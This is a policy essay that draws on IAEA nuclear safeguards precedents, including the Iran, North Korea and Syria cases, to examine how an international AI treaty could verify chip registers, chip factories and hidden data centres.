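Baker applied a similar formula to the whole world. If a serious violation required 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, and the world had 2.5 billion chips to check, inspectors would need 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year for a 90% chance of detection. He estimates that the IAEA examines a comparable number of items, about 140,000 a year. That result depends on the violation being large. For the same chance of detecting that 16 chips were missing from ten million, inspectors would need about 1.3 million checks.

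Seals would reduce the work for shipments and stores of spare chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls the IAEA's seals the most significant precedent for detailed inspection of hardware. In a working hall, technicians would often have to break seals to deal with failed chips. At the example's failure rate of just over 4% a year, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 30% for an eight-chip server and about 96% for a rack of 72 chips.

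In the halls, inspectors would have to rely more on cameras at the doors. Cameras work less well for chips than for plutonium, because a monitor at the door can also detect plutonium's radiation, while an H100 module emits no such radiation and fits in a rucksack. The largest clusters may need inspectors on the premises every day. Scher and colleagues cite a domestic precedent, the two resident inspectors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at each nuclear power plant.

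### Borrowed chips

An operator could also hide a shortage by borrowing. In nuclear safeguards, this means bringing in material from another plant for an inspection, so that inspectors count the same material in two places.

Suppose the company has a second cluster an hour's drive away. Inspectors visit Hall B on Monday and the other cluster on Thursday. To fill the gap, the company needs eight servers weighing about 130 kg each, which one lorry can carry to Hall B on Sunday and back on Tuesday. Inspectors who only count chips will find the right number at both clusters, but if they read serial numbers, they will find 64 chips in Hall B that are on the other cluster's list.

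The company could get around this by changing the labels, so inspectors should also test the keys inside the chips. They could ask every chip in both clusters to sign a random number within the same few minutes. A chip on a lorry could not respond, and no chip could respond from two places unless someone had copied its key. Within a single cluster, Baker would have inspectors watch the exits so that nobody could move chips from a room they had not yet checked into one they had already checked.

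Chips can also leave between inspections and come back. An operator could move a thousand H100s to an unmonitored building in February, complete a forbidden run and return them to their racks by March, and the closing count in December would still find every chip. Nuclear fuel irradiated in a secret reactor would be measurably different when it came back. For chips, knowing where they were all year matters more than finding them at the end of it, and that requires cameras or frequent electronic checks.

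### What happened to the count of Iran's centrifuges

The best nuclear precedent for counting chips is the monitoring of Iran's centrifuges under the 2015 nuclear deal. Ordinary safeguards agreements require accounts of uranium but not of the machines that enrich it. The deal also limited the machines. Iran cut the number of installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100 and put the rest into IAEA-monitored storage, from which it could take replacements for broken ones.

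The IAEA also counted centrifuge parts. Its tasks under the deal included monitoring the production and stocks of rotor tubes, bellows and assembled rotors (IAEA, 2024). The rotor is the spinning cylinder that separates the gas, and bellows are flexible joints that connect the tubes in some designs. No centrifuge works without a rotor, so there can't be more working centrifuges than rotors. A chip register could count stacks of high-bandwidth memory in the same way, since each H100 needs five working stacks and three companies make nearly all of the world's supply.

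The account began to fail in February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the deal's extra checks. The cameras kept running at first. Under a temporary arrangement, Iran would hold the recordings and hand them over at an unspecified later date, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report September 2021* (2021). If the IAEA had received a complete set, it could have reconstructed what the workshops had made.

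In June 2021 an attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj destroyed one of the IAEA's cameras, and the agency never recovered its recording. Iran then set up a new workshop in Isfahan and moved machines for making centrifuge parts to Natanz. Without the recordings, the IAEA could not confirm whether production in Isfahan had begun, according to a Reuters report in The Algemeiner, *Iran Moves Machines for Making Centrifuge Parts to Natanz* (2022). Two months later, Iran had the monitoring equipment removed. The IAEA put cameras back in some Isfahan workshops in 2023, but did not get their recordings either.

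According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2025), the IAEA treats its loss of knowledge about centrifuges as permanent, but says its loss of knowledge about uranium "urgently needs to be addressed". The difference is that new centrifuges are made from carbon fibre and metal that no one has accounted for.

Suppose the last reliable count was 10,000 rotors and inspectors later found 14,000. Iran might have made 4,000 in the meantime and shown them all, or made 6,000 and hidden 2,000. Counting the 14,000 more carefully would not tell the inspectors which was true. In *Iran's Centrifuges*, Iran Watch gives a table of the machines known to be at Iran's declared enrichment sites and warns that it is not an inventory of all the centrifuges in the country.

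Most States would be easier to monitor than Iran in this respect, because they buy their chips from abroad. If the cameras in a German data centre failed for a year, inspectors could reconstruct its deliveries from the records of the factory and the seller. The inspectors would still not know whether chips had left for a few weeks and come back. A State that makes its own chips, as China increasingly does, would be in much the same position as Iran, because a gap in the factory's records would be permanent.

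Cameras and counters in chip factories deserve priority over those in data centres. Baker proposes installing instruments on the production machines, tracking the factory's purchases of materials and monitoring its gates for undeclared shipments. If one of these three records failed, the other two would serve as a backup.

### Chips that nobody has registered

A register would have to begin with the millions of chips already sold, and nobody knows where all of them are. In June 2025 researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

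The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its controls. At about $31,000 each, that would be roughly 32,000 chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A register of chips should not be based on labels, because the network's members had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

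Export controls do not solve this problem on their own. Ansari observes that they rely on officials to detect chips diverted through third countries but include no means of detection.

Some proposals would use the chips themselves to help establish where they are. In the method that Scher and Thiergart describe, servers in known places send a chip a challenge and time its reply. A signal travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 200 km away. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer without the chip's key. The method could show that a chip is in Singapore and not in Shanghai, but could not distinguish Hall A from Hall B. Owners may prefer it because it reveals only a general location.

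The Chip Security Act, which US Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, called for location verification on export-controlled chips within six months of becoming law. In December 2025 Nvidia said it was developing software that could help data centre owners see where their chips were. Installation would be optional, so smugglers would not install it.

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shutdown features in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had them. An international register of AI chips would need a location check that neither the US government nor Nvidia controlled. Otherwise, China would have reason to treat the check as espionage.

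Because chipmaking is concentrated, inspectors could estimate how many chips a register has missed by treating the whole world as one accounting area, with the factories as its only entrances. If the factories had shipped ten million chips, owners had registered 9.7 million and inspectors had confirmed the destruction of 100,000, then 200,000 would be missing. This method wouldn't work for uranium, which many countries can mine. The estimate would leave out chips from a secret factory, and it would depend on which chips the treaty covered. Baker acknowledges that ordinary chips owned by individuals could become a loophole. Powerful gaming cards are the obvious example, since they can also run AI models.

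A register that covered 99% of ten million chips would leave out 100,000, enough for one of the world's larger clusters. At 99.9% it would leave out 10,000. Either gap might be tolerable for a treaty concerned with the very largest clusters, because anyone who gathered the missing chips in one place would need enough electricity to be noticed. But no register of existing chips is likely to be accurate enough for a limit of 16 chips.

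### Possession and use

Even a complete register would show only how much the chips could have computed. If all 81,336 chips in the closing count for the three buildings were H100s running at 10¹⁵ operations a second, they could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. The count would be the same whether they had been used to answer chatbot queries, used to train forbidden models or left idle all year.

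How much a chip count can verify depends on the rule. Scher and colleagues write that large-scale training can be prevented by making sure either that nobody has the hardware or that nobody uses it for that purpose. A chip count could provide most of the verification for a ban on possession or a cap on each country's chips. If States may keep their chips and use them for permitted work, inspectors can use the count to calculate how many chip-hours the operator has to explain, but they still need compute accounting to find out what the chips did in those hours.

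## Places defined without nuclear material: equipment, research and undeclared locations

Inspectors can count chips only in places they know about. The Additional Protocol offers some help with finding other places, because it requires States to declare certain locations that may hold no nuclear material. These locations matter because of the work people do or the equipment they make there, as a chip factory or an AI laboratory would.

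### Research that uses no uranium

Engineers can nearly complete a centrifuge without putting any uranium in it. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement alone, the IAEA might not learn about their workshop until the last stage. Article 2.a.(i) of the Protocol therefore requires a State to describe nuclear fuel cycle research that involves no nuclear material, and to give its location. The requirement applies to research that the State funds, authorises or controls, or that someone does on its behalf, even in another country. It covers seven fields, including enrichment, reactors and reprocessing.

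The article excludes basic science, medicine and agriculture. For borderline cases, the IAEA guidelines suggest asking whether the research would have a direct application if it succeeded, and whether that application would help to develop one of the listed processes. The declaration has to include a chemist who measures reaction rates to design a reprocessing plant, but not one who makes similar measurements to recover a medical isotope.

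The State can describe each project, including its aims and progress, in general terms, but it must give the exact address. If there is any doubt about the location, the IAEA asks for coordinates, because inspectors must be able to name the place they want to visit. When a project ends, the State reports it one last time.

The duty is weaker for private research that doesn't involve the State. Under Article 2.b.(i), the State need only make "every reasonable effort" to report it, and only for enrichment, reprocessing and some work on radioactive waste. Rosenthal and colleagues discuss this split between government and private research in terms of constitutional limits. A government can order its own laboratories to report, but it may lack the power to question a private firm. This gap is modest in nuclear work, but the weaker clause would be the main one in AI because companies do most of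 the leading research.

### Factories and exports on a list

Annex I of the Protocol lists 15 activities, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes, heavy water or nuclear-grade graphite, and building hot cells. Under Article 2.a.(iv), the State declares where any of these activities takes place and on what scale. In the IAEA's sample declarations for Ruritania, the company Rotating Machines can make and assemble about 200 centrifuges a year and made 20 during the period covered, all for the pilot enrichment plant. An analyst can compare the 20 with the machines installed at the plant and ask what the company did with its remaining capacity.

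A State has to declare only actual production. It does not have to declare a factory that could make rotor tubes but makes aircraft parts, or a firm that supplies the shielded windows for hot cells. But it must declare production for export, even if it has no use for the product.

For exports, Article 2.a.(ix) refers to a second list, Annex II. The exporting State reports what it sent, how much and when, and where the buyer intends to use it. The importing State has to confirm this only if the IAEA asks. Reports are due within 60 days of the end of each quarter, so the IAEA might learn at the end of May about equipment that left on 1 January. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the IAEA Secretariat had suggested verifying certain imports, but the idea was dropped before the drafting committee met.

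### How far inspectors may go

Declaring a place does not give inspectors the same rights there as at a reactor. The texts in the NPT Briefing Book set out several kinds of access, and they generally give the State more freedom to offer an alternative when a place is less closely connected to declared nuclear material.

| Where | What inspectors want to know | What the State may offer instead |
|---|---|---|
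| Strategic points in a facility | Do the accounts match the declared material? | Nothing, except by special arrangement in unusual circumstances |
| Any place on a site (Article 5.a) | Is there undeclared work near the declared plant? | Nothing, though it can manage what inspectors see |
| Declared research and factories, and places related to a site (Article 5.b) | Is the declaration correct and complete? | Every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means |
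| Any other place the IAEA names (Article 5.c) | Do traces there settle a question? | Samples from adjacent places, or other means |
| Special inspection (INFCIRC/153, paragraphs 73 and 77) | What is missing from the State's information? | No set substitute, but the State has to agree to the access |

If the State refuses a special inspection, the dispute can go to arbitration. The Board of Governors can avoid this delay by deciding that action is essential and urgent. The IAEA has rarely used special inspections. It carried one out in Romania in 1992, at the new government's request, and asked for one in North Korea the following year.

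Inspectors' powers also vary by place. At a factory under Article 5.b, they may look around, take samples, and read production and shipping records. At a place they choose under Article 5.c, they may at first take only environmental samples. They may look around and use radiation detectors only if the results do not resolve the question. None of these lists includes a right to interview staff.

Inspectors wipe a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory then searches the cloth for particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across and measures the isotopes in each one. A single particle can show that someone enriched uranium, and to what level. This is why access under Article 5.c can start with wiping surfaces for dust, and why dust from a neighbouring building may be an acceptable substitute for dust from the location itself.

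American law also requires the government to give the owner or occupant written notice before complementary access, according to the text on CounselStack. If the owner refuses, the government can ask a court for a warrant.

### North Korea's waste stores

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The government declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples from the plutonium, the waste and the equipment.

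The samples contradicted the declaration. Freshly separated plutonium contains almost no americium, but americium builds up at a known rate as one plutonium isotope decays, so the amount of americium shows when the plutonium was separated. The results pointed to at least three separations between 1989 and 1991. The isotopes in the waste also did not match those in the plutonium, which suggested that there was more plutonium somewhere.

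American satellite images suggested that two undeclared places near the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon were waste stores and that North Korea had tried to disguise them. The composition of reprocessing waste depends on the fuel it came from, so samples might have shown whether North Korea had separated grams or kilograms of plutonium. The North Korean government said that the places were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme.

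The IAEA asked for a special inspection in February 1993, and the Board gave North Korea a month to agree. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. It later suspended its withdrawal, and a 1994 deal with the United States postponed the question of the waste. The special inspection never took place, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

An Additional Protocol would have made the legal argument much shorter. The stores would have been part of the site under Article 18.b, so the IAEA could have requested access without grounds for suspicion. But a clearer right would not have stopped North Korea from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

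### Dair Alzour and the places linked to it

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria. The next year the United States told the IAEA that the building had been a reactor under construction. By then Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and their samples contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli missiles, which the IAEA thought unlikely.

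The IAEA asked to see three other places said to be functionally related to Dair Alzour. Syria kept inspectors out, and satellite images showed landscaping and the removal of large containers after the request. Article 2.b.(ii) of the Additional Protocol also uses the phrase "functionally related", but Syria had no Protocol, and the IAEA never asked for a special inspection. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor, and the Board found Syria in breach over that building alone.

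In 2024, 17 years after the bombing, inspectors took samples at the three places. At one of them they found many particles of processed natural uranium, which provided some of the missing evidence.

The rest came from Syria's new government, which took power after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. According to Soha's *Hàng tấn uranium hé lộ hoạt động hạt nhân bí mật* (2026), the government told the IAEA in July 2026 about a previously undisclosed uranium store. Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there, including 55 tonnes of fuel rods (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*). The total is more than seven significant quantities. The amount of fuel is also consistent with the reactor, since North Korea's similar one at Yongbyon takes about 50 tonnes.

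Digging at Dair Alzour exposed the cooling system. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said only the fuel remained to be loaded, and did not rule out that Syria had set off explosions to prevent an investigation (Newsbeast's *Ο μη δηλωμένος αντιδραστήρας από την εποχή του Μπασάρ αλ Άσαντ* (2026)). The Assad government had also hidden a fuel factory, according to News.at's *IAEA stellt 73 Tonnen Uran aus Assad-Ära in Syrien sicher*.

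The evidence lasted 19 years, even though the State had razed the main building. Inspectors found the uranium because a new government had no reason to protect the old one's secret, not because a right of access led them to it. Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026) still describes the store's location as undisclosed.

### Iran's undeclared locations

The IAEA's questions about Iran concerned four places the country had never declared: Turquzabad, Varamin, Marivan and Lavisan-Shian. The evidence linking them to the case was mostly documentary. In 2018 Israel took an archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran, and later that year its prime minister publicly named Turquzabad as a secret store.

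Inspectors found uranium particles in samples they took at Turquzabad in February 2019, although containers had already been removed from the site. In January 2020 they asked to visit Varamin and Marivan under the Additional Protocol, which Iran had signed but was applying only provisionally. Iran did not allow the visits until August and September. Inspectors found uranium particles at both places, although Iran had demolished most of the buildings at Varamin in 2004. The IAEA believes Varamin had been a pilot plant for converting uranium.

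At Lavisan-Shian, by contrast, Iran had razed the site and carried away soil in 2003 and 2004. The IAEA saw no value in going there and had to rely on documents and other information. Thorough cleaning can therefore sometimes remove the evidence that inspectors would look for on site.

The IAEA stopped pursuing Marivan in 2023 after Iran provided explanations. In May 2025 it concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at the other three locations. On 12 June the Board found that Iran had breached its obligations by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material at several undeclared locations (Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, 2026). In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

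Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, replied in November that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring would reverse cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. He has a point about the bombed plants, which inspectors could visit before the attacks. His argument does not apply to the older complaint, because the Board made its finding the day before Israel attacked.

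Iran declared an enrichment plant in June 2025, but inspectors still don't know where it is. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnels at Isfahan, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but inspectors can do almost nothing with a declaration that doesn't include an exact address.

### Chip factories and developers' offices

Annex I transfers well to chip factories. An AI version could list the manufacture of AI chips, high-bandwidth memory and lithography machines, and the packaging that joins chips to memory. There are few of these plants, and they are large and hard to move. Inspectors would want the right to read production and shipping records, a right Article 5.b already gives them at nuclear workshops.

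They would have to check the factory's capacity as well as its declared output. A standard 300 mm silicon wafer holds about 60 processors the size of an H100. If half of them work, 100 unrecorded wafers would yield about 3,000 chips. A large factory can process tens of thousands of wafers a month, so an annual declaration like Ruritania's, with rounded capacity and output, would be far too coarse to reveal 100 unrecorded ones.

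The rule on exports would suit chipmaking machines better than chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. Installing one takes months, so a report that arrives five months after the export is still useful. But in that time, a thousand exported H100s could complete ten runs at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

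The work in AI developers' offices corresponds to the research in Article 2.a.(i), but the IAEA's two questions would classify it poorly. A better training algorithm applies directly to training, whether the model will read X-rays or write computer viruses, so nearly every AI group in the world would have to declare its work. Drafters could narrow the duty either to projects that use more than a set amount of computing or to those that aim to cut the cost of training large models. The first test is much easier to check, but it would miss research that uses little computing and makes future training cheaper.

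Inspectors would also learn little from visiting an office, because they would only see people working at computers, and the code might be on a server in another country. They would learn more by talking to the staff. Article 6 of the Protocol doesn't include a right to interviews, but an AI agreement should, with protection for anyone who speaks up.

### Places that store model weights

Places that store weights are the hardest to define. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fit on a drive the size of a matchbox. An encrypted copy looks like random data, so an inspector could search a whole building and still not be able to rule out a copy. Unlike North Korea's nuclear waste, the same model can also be in ten countries at once.

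States could still declare the authorised stores, with the name of each model and the hash of its file. Inspectors could then check whether a model in use was the one on the register and whether the operator had guarded the copies against theft. These checks would help secure the registered copies but would not reveal any others, so a treaty should not rely on finding forbidden models by searching for the places that hold them.

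### Finding a hidden data centre

A suspected data centre is much easier to look for than a file, and in one respect easier than a uranium workshop. If inspectors open a warehouse and find furniture, they know that no large cluster is running there that day. Past use is harder to establish. A thousand H100s in 125 servers weigh about 16 tonnes and would fit on a large lorry, so 24 hours' notice could be enough to remove them. The transformers and cable trays left behind, like the pipes at Dair Alzour, would show what the building was for, but not whether chips had ever been installed or what they had computed.

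A cloth can detect small amounts of work, years later, in a place that the State has cleaned. Nobody has found a substitute that does all of this, though each proposed replacement does part of it.

A thousand H100s would take 12 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and would use roughly 390 megawatt-hours of electricity, including cooling, about what 37 American homes use in a year. This would be hard to notice in the records of a factory that already uses several megawatts. A cluster of 100,000 would draw 140 megawatts, which few buildings do. Electricity bills outlast the chips, and someone other than the data centre keeps them, which helps a government that is looking for a dishonest company. A government that is hiding the cluster itself may control the electricity company or use its own generators.

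**Heat.** Nearly all of that power leaves the building as heat, which cameras can detect. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American legal group, published thermal images of the gas turbines at xAI's first data centre in Memphis. The city's mayor had said that only 15 of the 35 turbines were in use, but the images showed that this was false, with at least 33 giving off heat. However, the images were taken from an aircraft over a known address, and a hostile State would not permit the flight. Free images from the American Landsat satellites have thermal pixels about 100 metres across, too coarse to distinguish a small cluster inside a warm factory. A thermal image, like a single power reading, also cannot show what was running last month.

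Ordinary satellite images are better for tracing a site's history, because archives go back years and show construction. But Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 1 were unsteady even with these images, though its owner was not hiding it. A data centre in a tunnel or an old factory would be even harder to assess. Images are most useful for the largest new buildings, which their owners also tend to announce.

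**Purchase records.** In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in data centres in western China, mostly in Xinjiang. It found the plans in investment approvals, tender documents and company filings. These documents pointed to particular places and are the closest recent parallel to the paper trail that led inspectors to Turquzabad. But they recorded intentions, and Bloomberg could not establish that the companies had obtained the chips. Records of completed sales have limits too, because they may not show who is using the chips. In October 2025 the *New York Times* reported that American officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's chips, was helping Chinese firms get round export controls.

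Purchase records are probably the best of the four for small and medium-sized clusters, since they survive after the chips have moved and sellers abroad keep copies. For very large clusters, power and satellite images are harder to falsify. All four work better together, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a country has 10,000 industrial buildings with enough power for a cluster, and five of them contain hidden clusters. A satellite survey flags 90% of those five and 1% of the other buildings. That produces a list of about 105 buildings, only four or five of which contain clusters. If purchase records independently flag half of the hidden clusters and 1% of the other buildings, about three buildings will appear on both lists, and two of them will contain clusters. Inspectors could reasonably ask to enter all three, but they would miss more than half of the hidden clusters.

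Inspectors would then need a right of access unlike Article 5.c, which has them sample first and look later. There would be nothing to sample, so they should be able to look within hours of the request. A State that objected could cover screens and keep inspectors out of offices, as long as they could see the racks. The idea of adjacent places has a counterpart in the nearest substation, where a reading might show that a building draws too little power for a large cluster. The reading would have to come from the inspectors' own instrument, and it would describe only that day.

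The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger model for inspecting undeclared locations than the IAEA's special inspection. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member State, with as little as 12 hours' notice of the inspectors' arrival in the country, and only a three-quarters vote of the convention's Executive Council can stop it. No State used this right in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because making an accusation that proves wrong is embarrassing. An AI body that relied on challenge inspections would also need some routine visits to suspected places, so that requesting an inspection did not amount to an accusation.
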